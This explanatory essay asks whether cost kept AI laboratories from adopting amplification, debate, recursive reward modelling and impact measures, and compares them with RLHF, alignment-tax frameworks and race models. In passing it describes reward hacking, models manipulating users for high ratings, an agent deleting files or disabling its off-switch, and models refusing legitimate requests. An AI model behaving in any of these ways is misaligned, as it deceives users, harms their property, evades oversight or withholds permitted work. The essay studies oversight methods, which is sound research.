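# Did cost keep AI laboratories from using amplification, debate and impact measures?

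## The proposed schemes, the method laboratories used, and the question of cost

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their users intend. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) framed the problem around agents, which are systems that take a sequence of actions in an environment. They defined an agent as aligned when it behaves in accordance with its user's intentions. They left aside whose intentions should count and how to weigh one user's against another's.

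Between about 2016 and 2020, researchers published several schemes for keeping AI systems aligned even when their supervisors could no longer check them. They included amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and impact measures. Many of the researchers worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, two leading AI laboratories. To train commercial models, however, laboratories used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a simpler method that several of the same researchers had developed.

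### Where human judgement runs out

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some indication of how good each of its outputs is. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go, but it takes a person to judge whether a car is driving well. They called a third group of tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such a task nor take in enough information to judge how well a machine has done it. The results may show up eventually, in growth figures for instance, but years too late to be much use for training.

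Designers in that position usually use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises satisfaction scores hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Researchers had already seen a small version of this in Atari games. Leike and colleagues reproduced a result in which an agent was trained against a fixed, learned model of the reward, and the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score fell sharply. Earning high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given, without doing the task well, is called reward hacking.

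Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided. The term originally had a narrower meaning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used it for objectives that are too expensive to evaluate often. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and that cannot ask someone about every object. People know the right answer in such cases, so a laboratory can get better supervision by paying for more checking. By 2018 the concern had widened to include cases where the people checking would get the answer wrong, a problem that more hours of the same checking do not fix.

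Suppose a model writes a hundred-page report on the design of a chemical plant and concludes that the plant is safe to build. An engineer has one day to decide whether the report is sound. She can check some of the reasoning and calculations, but she may miss a fatal error that lies in how an assumption on page 12 combines with a table on page 80. If her verdict sets the model's reward, a convincing but unsound report gets the same reward as a sound one, so training pushes the model towards writing whatever she will approve.

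### Four schemes

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed amplification in October 2018. In this scheme, the engineer splits the question "is this design safe?" into easier ones, such as what pressure the report assumes in the reactor and whether the relief valve on page 80 can cope with that pressure. She puts each question to a copy of the model she is helping to train, then combines the answers. If $H$ is the human and $X$ the model, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ denotes the team of $H$ and several copies of $X$. In the next step, called distillation, $X$ learns to give the slower team's answer in one go. Copies of the improved $X$ then help the human in the next round.

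At the start $X$ answers at random and the human does all the work. $X$ learns to answer easy questions first, which helps the team answer slightly harder ones, and $X$ then learns from those answers too. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines the results, and it generates the training data in her place. Nobody has to read the whole report. The scheme works only if hard questions can be split into parts that someone can answer separately. The first experiments could not test this on people, because a hand-written program stood in for the human.

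Debate also came from OpenAI, a few months earlier. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a zero-sum game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the example, one model claims that the plant is safe. The other replies that the relief valve is too small and shows the judge the relevant lines of the table. The first must rebut that point or lose. The judge reads only the passages that the two models bring up. After training, the model answers questions without a debate.

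The scheme rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues thought this needed testing, but they could show why it might hold. Suppose the report relies on a simulation of a million steps, and its defender misstates the final result. The opponent asks for the defender's figure at the halfway point and says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half, and after about twenty rounds they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check. This method fails if the simulation involves chance. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, gives a general version of the argument. A judge who can quickly check a proposed answer can supervise problems in the class known as NP. If the same judge watches a perfectly played debate, the range extends to PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game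 of Go. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect real models to reach that limit.

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out in November 2018, trained assistants help the engineer judge a model's work. She first trains a model $A_1$ on a task that she can judge unaided, such as checking calculations or summarising a chapter. $A_1$ then helps her judge the work of $A_2$, $A_2$ helps with $A_3$, and so on up to the model that writes the report. Leike and colleagues gave a similar example, in which one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another reviews whether the experiments were done properly and whether the paper reports them accurately. They regarded the method as a form of amplification in which the assisted human supplies a reward instead of answers to imitate. The method assumes that judging work is generally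 easier than producing it. They listed as an open question whether small mistakes by one assistant would grow into larger ones in the next.

Impact measures are meant to limit the damage when the objective is wrong or incomplete, not to improve the engineer's judgement of the report. They penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, or its own power over them, more than the task requires. If the agent writing the report has access to the firm's computers, it might delete a colleague's files to make room for its simulations, because its reward doesn't account for the files. Amodei and colleagues suggested such a penalty in 2016, using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its way. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed measuring impact against a world in which nobody had ever switched the system on.

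At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ is the distance between the state that the agent has brought about and some baseline state, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable $\beta$ the agent walks round the vase, because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when someone has asked for an omelette. The hard choices are the baseline and the distance. Krakovna and colleagues measured distance by how many states the agent had made harder to reach, averaged over all possible states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, took a set of other goals that the agent might have had, which could be random ones, and added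 up how far an action changed its ability to pursue each:

$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the future reward that the agent could collect under goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

### What laboratories did instead

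RLHF in its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of an agent playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which was better. A reward model then learned to predict the choices. If it assigns total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ to the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

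$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

so that a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. The agent trained against this learned reward, and about an hour of human comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, or user requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward, to train the language model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, rewarding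 answers that the reward model scored highly.

At the chemical plant, engineers would write some reports and rank others, and the reward model would score the rest. The rankings are only as good as the engineers' ability to tell a sound report from one that is merely plausible. RLHF therefore extends human feedback to many more cases, but does not by itself correct feedback that is mistaken. The schemes for better judgement were meant to address this problem, and they could have done so within RLHF, since a debate or a set of assistants can supply the verdicts from which a reward model learns.

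### The puzzle

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield reported in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as amplification and debate in production. No developer is known to have trained a released model with an impact measure either. Laboratories' disclosures suggest that they use RLHF and its descendants. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), which describes the model's training and safety tests, mentions data from human trainers and reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra (2026) to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

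These descriptions are so general that "grading" could cover many procedures, and a laboratory might use something like debate in training without announcing it. Laboratories may also borrow part of a scheme, for example by having a model write critiques for human raters without training two models against each other in front of a judge. It is safe to say only that no public record shows a released model trained with the full version of any of the four schemes.

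Ignorance cannot explain why laboratories did not adopt these schemes. Paul Christiano co-wrote the papers that introduced amplification and debate, as well as the 2017 and 2022 papers on RLHF. Jan Leike led the work on recursive reward modelling and co-led the team behind the 2022 paper. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, went on to run Anthropic. Laboratories also can no longer cite the weakness of the models. In 2018 Irving and colleagues fairly noted that dialogue systems were far from human performance, so debate in ordinary language was not yet feasible. By 2026, according to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each reporting that AI wrote 75 per cent or more of their new code, and their human reviewers were struggling with the volume.

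The cost explanation holds that laboratories left these schemes unused because they took too much compute, labour or time, or sacrificed too much capability, for a company facing competitors. This is initially plausible, since every scheme adds something to plain RLHF, whether extra model runs, extra human work or a limit on what the agent may do. The designers recognised this problem early, and Leike and colleagues explicitly required that aligned agents be no more expensive and perform no worse than others. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed each proposal partly on whether a leading team could adopt it without losing its lead.

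If cost kept laboratories from using these schemes, they should adopt cheaper versions, and the existing versions too as computing gets cheaper. Research funders could then do the most good by paying for efficiency, and a rule that imposed the same expense on every competitor might also work. If the obstacle was something else, none of this will help. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for instance, criticises work on debate for neglecting how a model would learn the right answers in training at all. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safety methods for autonomous systems, rates the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and calls it premature to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for production use. As late as May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) was still investigating whether debate gives a weaker judge better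 reward labels than looking at the answer alone.

The cost explanation also risks being true by definition. Any unfinished method can be called expensive, since finishing it would take money and time. The explanation is informative only if a laboratory had a version that worked, or could have been reasonably confident of developing one, and turned it down because of the price.

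## Theory: the kinds of cost and what competition should select

Whether cost kept laboratories from using a scheme depends on what counts as a cost. AI safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean any extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. This need not be money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on an online forum, includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance. It also describes one extreme in which the tax is zero, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and another in which alignment makes the system useless, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned system and none at all.

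### From extra time to a tax

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, who thought of the cost mainly as time. His 2017 page *aligning adds time*, now on the Alignment Forum, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes every shortcut. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the reckless project needed two, and at least twelve if the reckless project needed ten.

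Yudkowsky expected the extra time to go on many precautions. The careful team might build a second AI to inspect the first, send major decisions through people, and avoid large neural networks wherever it needs to understand how a component works. It would stop to investigate anything surprising, while a reckless team would try patches until the system ran again. He supported the estimate with comparisons to other engineering, such as NASA software that is almost free of bugs but costs 100 times as much per line. The comparisons make some delay plausible, but they suit a project that gets only one attempt, like the launch of a space probe. A company can correct a chatbot after release, so it has less reason to take that much care in advance.

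The earliest use of *alignment tax* in Wiktionary's entry for the term comes from a talk Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

According to Rohin Shah's summary of the talk in the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax. One is to help developers pay it, by persuading important actors to care about alignment or by making agreements that let them pay it together. The other is to reduce it through technical research, either by improving algorithms that researchers already know how to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that already perform best. Christiano worked on aligning the best performers, and amplification was part of that work. He hoped to find a general way to transform a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement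 learning, so that any later improvement in the ordinary version would carry over to the aligned one.

Christiano's alignment tax applies to getting a system to try to do what people want, not to making it competent, as Shah (2019) pointed out in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*. A single training run can do both. When a laboratory pays people to rank a model's answers, part of the money goes toward making the model try to follow instructions and part toward making it better at following them. Nobody can divide the expense exactly, so estimates of the alignment tax depend partly on what the estimator counts as alignment.

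### Three ways of dividing the cost

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax by what a developer gives up. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax consists of researcher time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release. A pretrained model has learned from large amounts of text but has had no alignment training.

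Two earlier schemes use different categories. Hubinger separated training competitiveness, his test of whether a leading team could keep its lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Two months earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had distinguished performance, cost and date. In Kokotajlo's terms, a system is cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate than its rivals, and date-competitive if developers can create it about as early.

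| What the developer gives up | Leike: tax | Hubinger: competitiveness | Kokotajlo: competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the finished system | Performance | Performance | Performance |
| Extra computing for each answer | Performance | Performance | Cost |
| Labour and computing during development | Development | Training | Cost |
| Time before release | Time-to-deployment | Training | Date |

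The match is only approximate. Leike compared an aligned model with an unaligned twin, so any shortfall counts as a tax. Hubinger asked whether the system could fill an economic role, which a slightly weaker model might still do. His test of training also depends on who is doing the training. A team a year ahead of its rivals can accept a six-month delay and stay in front, but a team level with its rivals would fall behind.

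Which cost matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo sketched one future in which the first AI past a certain level improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that takes 100 days longer to build its system then loses, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. In another future, AI gradually takes over the economy across several decades, so price and performance decide which systems spread, and an early start hardly matters. In a third, powerful factions are in a long political struggle, and each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price. He offered these as illustrations, not as the futures he thought most likely. Commercial laboratories face a mixture, since customers compare price and quality, and a late model loses sales to rivals already available.

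### Converting lost performance into computing

Researchers usually measure a performance tax by the drop in a model's scores on standard tests. Leike preferred to measure how much extra computing the aligned model needs per use to match the unaligned model's performance. This expresses the drop in quality as something close to a monetary cost.

Suppose an aligned model gives slightly worse answers than its unaligned twin. The laboratory can have it write two answers to every question and keep the better one, a procedure known as best-of-2. If that makes up the difference, the laboratory now pays for two answers where it used to pay for one, so the tax is 100 per cent. More generally, if the model has to write $n$ answers on a fraction $f$ of tasks and one answer on the rest, and all the answers cost the same, the tax is

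$$T = f(n-1)$$

Leike's second example was a model that needs best-of-4 on 10 per cent of tasks. The formula gives a tax of 0.1 × 3, or 30 per cent. For 100 tasks, the model writes 130 answers, one for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other 10. Leike gave 40 per cent because he multiplied the 10 per cent by four, which counts the answer the model would have written anyway as extra. This error does not affect his argument.

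The conversion works only if more computing can recover what the model has lost. If a model always refuses a legitimate request, or an impact measure rules out an action the task requires, running the model more times doesn't help. Leike counted restrictions of this sort as a performance tax too. He cited DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and ended up with fewer users than either. He added that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

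A laboratory can also move a cost from one category to another, for example by using distillation in amplification. If the trained model answers as well as the slower team of copies, answering customers' questions costs no more than before, and the expense becomes a development tax. A one-off expense of 10 million dollars, spread over 10 billion answers, adds a tenth of a cent to each. Leike also noted that most of the development cost of alignment training at the time did not depend on the size of the model, so it would shrink as a share of the budget as models grew. Large laboratories should therefore be able to afford a scheme much more easily if they pay for it during training than if they pay for it with every answer.

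Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Companies selling access to language models often have similar pretrained models, and their customers can easily switch supplier, so a company that is 10 per cent more expensive could lose many customers in the long run. This was a judgement made without measurements of how customers respond to price, and it concerns a tax that brings the customer nothing in return.

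He did not think competition was the only reason to avoid a tax. Even a company without rivals would earn less from a weaker model and lose revenue each day it delayed a release. So evidence that a laboratory disliked an expense does not show that competitors forced it to economise.

Leike saw much more room for expensive methods in automated alignment research, where AI systems would help work out how to align other AI systems, because their output does not compete for customers. In his example, the computing for this research would cost 1 per cent as much as developing a new model. A tax of 1,000 per cent, or ten times the original amount, would raise that to 11 per cent. Leike concluded that a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. In the same example, a hundredfold tax would make the research cost slightly more than developing the model itself.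 That tax would be easier to accept if the starting cost were much lower, or if the research found a lasting solution that nobody had to pay for again. Delay would still matter, since the research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to align.

### When a method is worth adopting

A cost by itself does not settle whether a laboratory will adopt a method. The following condition comes from none of these works and is only a simple device for comparing explanations. A laboratory adopts a method if

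$$G + S > C$$

Here $G$ is the commercial gain, such as extra sales from a better product. $S$ is the safety benefit that the laboratory itself captures, and $C$ is the full cost, including labour, computing, delay and customers lost to rivals. $G$ and $S$ are expected values, so if the engineers think a method has a one in ten chance of working, they should count only a tenth of the gain and safety benefit it would bring if it worked.

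$S$ is usually smaller than the whole safety benefit. If a method prevents an accident that would have harmed a million people, the laboratory avoids lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and its staff may value the result for its own sake. But most of the benefit goes to people who pay the laboratory nothing for it.

A laboratory can therefore leave a method unused because the gain is small as well as because the cost is large. A method that costs 20 million dollars and brings in 50 million passes the test, while one that costs 1 million and brings in nothing measurable fails. Doubts about whether training by debate works, or helps the judge at all, lower $G$ and $S$ but don't change $C$.

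A laboratory's other spending helps show whether it rejected a method because the gain was small or because the cost was large. If it turned down one alignment method and then adopted another that cost twice as much, it could evidently have afforded the first, and must have rejected it at least partly because the expected benefit was too small.

### What race models add

The condition treats each laboratory separately, but the number of customers a laboratory loses depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that dependence as a race between $n$ teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise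 causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and $1-e$ to each of the others, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same $s$ and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than seeing a rival win. On the other hand, it already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in that event it now runs $\varepsilon$ more risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when $se/\mu = 1/n$, which gives

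$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, both take full precautions. Knowledge makes matters worse. When each of two bitter rivals learns its own capability, or both learn each other's as well, the chance of disaster goes up from one half to two thirds.

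In this model, competing teams all choose full safety if $\mu$ is at least as large as $en$, because skill then counts for so much more than corner-cutting. They skimp on safety only when doing so gives them a large enough advantage. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little reward, which is close to Christiano's idea of reducing the tax. But they assumed that safety always slows a team down and never makes its product more attractive. The model can therefore show what would follow if debate or amplification put a laboratory behind, but not whether either would.

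Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, dropped the assumption that safety always hurts performance. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance is $p = BX_p^{\beta}$ and its safety is

$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing spent on each, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive that spending is. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the returns diminish. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and $s$ gives the odds that it does not cause a disaster. The size of the safety tax is $\theta$. If $\theta$ is large, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. It can also be close to zero or negative, which Jensen and colleagues thought might happen when only safe systems sell. They gave the example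 of self-driving cars.

Their results complicate the idea that cheaper computing will bring expensive alignment schemes into use. When the developers are identical, a fall in the price of computing makes a disaster more likely if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and less likely if it is smaller, because developers buy more performance as well as more safety. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half and a developer doubles its spending on each of performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29 per cent if $\theta$ is 2 and improve by about 19 per cent if $\theta$ is one half.

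Jensen and colleagues also found that a very large subsidy to one developer could make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals could no longer compete and it was free to be careful, but that smaller subsidies could do harm. They reached these conclusions by solving the game numerically for many sets of values and did not prove them in general.

### Four predictions

If cost governs adoption, laboratories choosing among methods with similar benefits should adopt the less costly ones first. In the race models, too, the precautions that survive are those that slow a team down least. But the order of adoption is weak evidence that cost governs, because less costly methods tend to be simple, and engineers can usually get a simple method working sooner. Laboratories that ignored cost and used whatever was ready would adopt many of the same methods in the same order. The prediction is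 more useful when two methods were about equally well developed but differed in cost.

Competition should also lead laboratories to adopt costly methods that improve the product. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores, a negative tax, and the 2022 essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* offers a reason. Safety is to some degree a capability, since a system that is not safe at all is not useful. The essay compares AI to cars. The first cars were so dangerous that manufacturers had to make them safer before they could be of much use. Later safety features made driving less pleasant, and manufacturers now leave out some that would save lives. An alignment method could likewise help sales up to a point and then hurt them. If laboratories spend heavily on methods that improve their products but ignore inexpensive ones that do not, the lack of commercial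 gain explains their choices better than cost does.

A third prediction is that laboratories should adopt a method after its cost falls. This separates the cost explanation from its rivals better than the first two predictions do, because a scheme that does not work will not start working when it becomes cheap. The cost that falls has to be the one that prevented adoption. Cheaper computing does little to reduce the cost of a scheme that needs months of expert labour. The work of Jensen and colleagues suggests that the method must also become cheaper relative to other uses of the same money. If the price of all computing halves, a laboratory may spend the whole saving on a more capable model. Even a clear case of adoption after a fall in cost may not show that cost was the obstacle, since better models can make a scheme both cheaper to run and more likely to work.

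Finally, costly methods should spread when rivals have to pay for them too, or when failures hurt the product. Leike limited his warning about competitive markets to the case where universal alignment standards are not enforced. If every laboratory has to bear the same expense, none loses customers to a rival that avoids it, although the methods still take as much labour, computing and time.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how large the difference might be for delay. His model follows three laboratories from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing and 69 months under a common rule that sets how much of their computing goes into research on new capabilities. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down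 only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size. Gan took several of the figures from another group's worked example and set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would put half their computing into research.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop. He concluded that the accord would not slow the race, since each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

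Failures can deter unsafe development as a rule would, if they cost the developer enough. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers share each round's revenue in proportion to their speed. Unsafe developers move faster and avoid the extra cost of safety, but they earn nothing in a round if caught. With two developers, revenue of 100 per round, a safety cost of 5 and an unsafe method that is three times as fast, each developer earns 45 per round if both are safe. A developer that switches to the unsafe method earns 75 if it isn't caught, so switching no longer pays once the chance of being caught exceeds 40 per cent.

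Other models produce a range of risk in which either outcome is stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two developers, each either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe developer may lose everything. Both choose to be unsafe if the chance of that loss is below about 51 per cent, and safe if it is above 92 per cent. In between, each does best by matching the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern for two firms that choose how fast to develop. The firms race when the hazard is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in the middle range.

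*Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. Two laboratories with the same costs and the same fear of an accident could therefore both adopt an expensive safety method or both reject it, depending on what each expected the other to do.

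## What the designers said their schemes would cost

The researchers who proposed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling expected laboratories to compare the cost of an aligned system with that of an unaligned one. They wrote before anyone had trained a large model with any of these schemes, so their papers and essays contain requirements, arguments and a few estimates, but no measured costs.

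### Christiano's standard

In February 2017, twenty months before he and his colleagues published amplification, Christiano said that solutions to alignment should be secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works even in the worst case, not only on the inputs its designers tried. A scalable method keeps working as learning algorithms improve. A competitive method produces a system as efficient and capable as the best that people could build by any means. Christiano thought competitiveness ruled out special engineering for each application, large amounts of extra data or computing, and bans on particular techniques.

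He also gave a more exact test. A method succeeds if the fraction of resources that goes on alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If a system of power $N$ takes total resources $R(N)$, of which $A(N)$ go on alignment, the test is

$$\frac{A(N)}{R(N)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \text{ grows}$$

If alignment required 10 million dollars of human labelling whatever the size of the model, the labelling would take 10 per cent of a 100 million dollar budget but only 0.1 per cent of a 10 billion dollar budget. The method would pass because its share of the budget shrinks as the budget grows. A method that relies on best-of-2, which generates two answers and keeps the better one, would fail because half the computing for answers is overhead at every model size.

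Christiano's test is stricter than what a laboratory would require before adopting a method. A method that permanently added 3 per cent to costs would fail the test, yet a company might gladly pay that for a better product. A method can also pass the test and still be too expensive to use this year. Failing the test would therefore not, by itself, explain why a laboratory left a method unused.

One of Christiano's two reasons for demanding so much was that nobody could use an uncompetitive method alone. Whoever accepted the largest risk of catastrophe would build the most efficient systems, and only regulation or an international agreement could prevent that. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of alignment, but thought that the greater the loss, the harder it would be to reach an agreement.

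Christiano's other reason was that people are bad at estimating the penalty. They can easily see that a method forbids a useful technique, but it is very hard to predict how far behind its users will fall. Researchers who accept a penalty because they expect it to be small can easily be too optimistic, and accepting none leaves them less room to deceive themselves. If he was right, a laboratory that rejected a scheme for its expected penalty before trying it was acting on a guess.

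He acknowledged that the three requirements might be impossible to meet, and if so, he wanted to know exactly why. One commenter on the Alignment Forum thought them very hard to satisfy and perhaps unnecessary. Researchers might spend years looking for a guarantee of safety when a system without one would have worked well enough in practice.

### How amplification was meant to pass

At first sight amplification fails badly. Suppose an overseer splits a question into ten, someone splits each of those into ten more, and the process goes three levels deep. The number of consultations needed for one answer is

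$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$$

If people do the work and spend five minutes on each consultation, the answer takes almost 93 hours of labour. A fourth level would raise the number of consultations to 11,111.

Distillation removes the need to assemble this tree. Training covers one level per round, starting with the simplest questions, so four rounds reach the top. After the first round, each training example takes one overseer and ten model calls, because the copies that answer her have already been trained on the level below and don't need to make further calls. The released model needs one call per answer. Christiano and colleagues hoped it would approximate the behaviour of an exponentially large team of overseers, although it might reach its answers in a quite different way.

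If the overseers again spent five minutes on each example, 10,000 examples in each of the four rounds would take them about 3,300 hours. Producing 36 answers with the full tree would take about the same amount of labour.

The working version was close to this sketch. Christiano and colleagues used between three and ten calls to produce each training example, and trained on each example about ten times before discarding it. Producing the examples took roughly as much computing as training on them, which doubled the total. A second machine produced the examples while the first was training, so the work took no longer. They also had the model process each long document once and reuse the result for every question about it, which made training about ten times faster. For the chemical plant, the model would process the hundred-page report once and use the result to answer all the engineer's subquestions.

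A doubling does not shrink as models grow, so it passes Christiano's test only if this stage becomes a small part of the whole training budget. But the comparison was with training on correct answers, which nobody has for the questions amplification was meant to address. A laboratory using amplification would realistically compete with one that trains on a signal that is easy to collect and roughly right, such as user satisfaction.

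Three expenses remain after distillation, and the largest is probably human time. The model that imitates the overseer first needs examples of her work, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require far more examples than their algorithmic puzzles did. Some examples also have to come from experts, since it takes an engineer to break a question about a relief valve into smaller questions.

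The scheme also takes time because its four rounds of training must run in order. A model cannot learn to combine answers that it does not yet give reliably, so extra machines can only speed up each round. If each round took a month, the scheme would add four months before release. The 2018 version trained continuously, without gaps between rounds, but the model still had to master easy questions before hard ones.

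Distillation also loses some accuracy. A model that imitates a team is usually a little less accurate than the team, and the next team relies on that model. Suppose the model gets 99 per cent of the simplest questions right and an overseer needs all ten replies to be correct. Her team succeeds $0.99^{10}$ of the time, or about 90 per cent. Even if the model copies that team perfectly, the team one level up succeeds only $0.99^{100}$ of the time, or about 37 per cent. These figures are pessimistic because they assume that errors are independent and that the overseer catches none of them. An overseer who notices that two replies conflict can ask again.

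A laboratory might try to recover the lost quality by letting the released model consult ten copies of itself before each answer. It would then pay for eleven calls instead of one, a performance tax of 1,000 per cent.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Debate also requires most of its work during training, since the released system only has to give the first model's opening answer. During training, a debate with six statements produces eight pieces of text, including the two opening answers, and a judge has to read them all. An agent that takes actions needs a debate for each action, so a task with 200 steps would need 200 debates.

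A debate is still much shorter than the tree of questions behind it, because it follows a single line of argument. In the example above, a debate would cover four questions, one at each level, instead of 1,111. This reduction depends on the debaters being good enough to find the line that matters.

Irving and colleagues proposed saving the judges' time by training a reward model to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF. They expected the reward model to need less training data than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. People would still have to judge some debates, and each verdict would probably take longer than choosing between two short answers.

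Debate's designers also came close to stating the cost explanation in advance. They recognized that a model might need more capacity to play the debate game than to know the answer, which would make systems trained by debate weaker than others and debate "less likely to be used". They had some reasons for hope. Ordinary reinforcement learning often trains an auxiliary network that the finished system does not use, so debate might not be unusually wasteful. Looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think, and strong models might do it anyway. Users may also not want answers that no one can explain, though that would increase the benefit of debate rather than lower its cost.

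Irving and colleagues worried more about human input. A rival might train its model in a simulated environment with little connection to human goals and collect experience much faster than people can judge debates. A reward model would narrow that gap, but they did not claim it would close the gap completely.

Leike and colleagues thought recursive reward modelling could meet their own requirement of costing no more than other methods, for several reasons. With a reward model, the user doesn't have to judge every action, which matters when an agent needs weeks of play to learn one Atari game. A laboratory can switch to a better agent whenever reinforcement learning improves. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain of assistants gets longer. Customers also need only the last agent in the chain.

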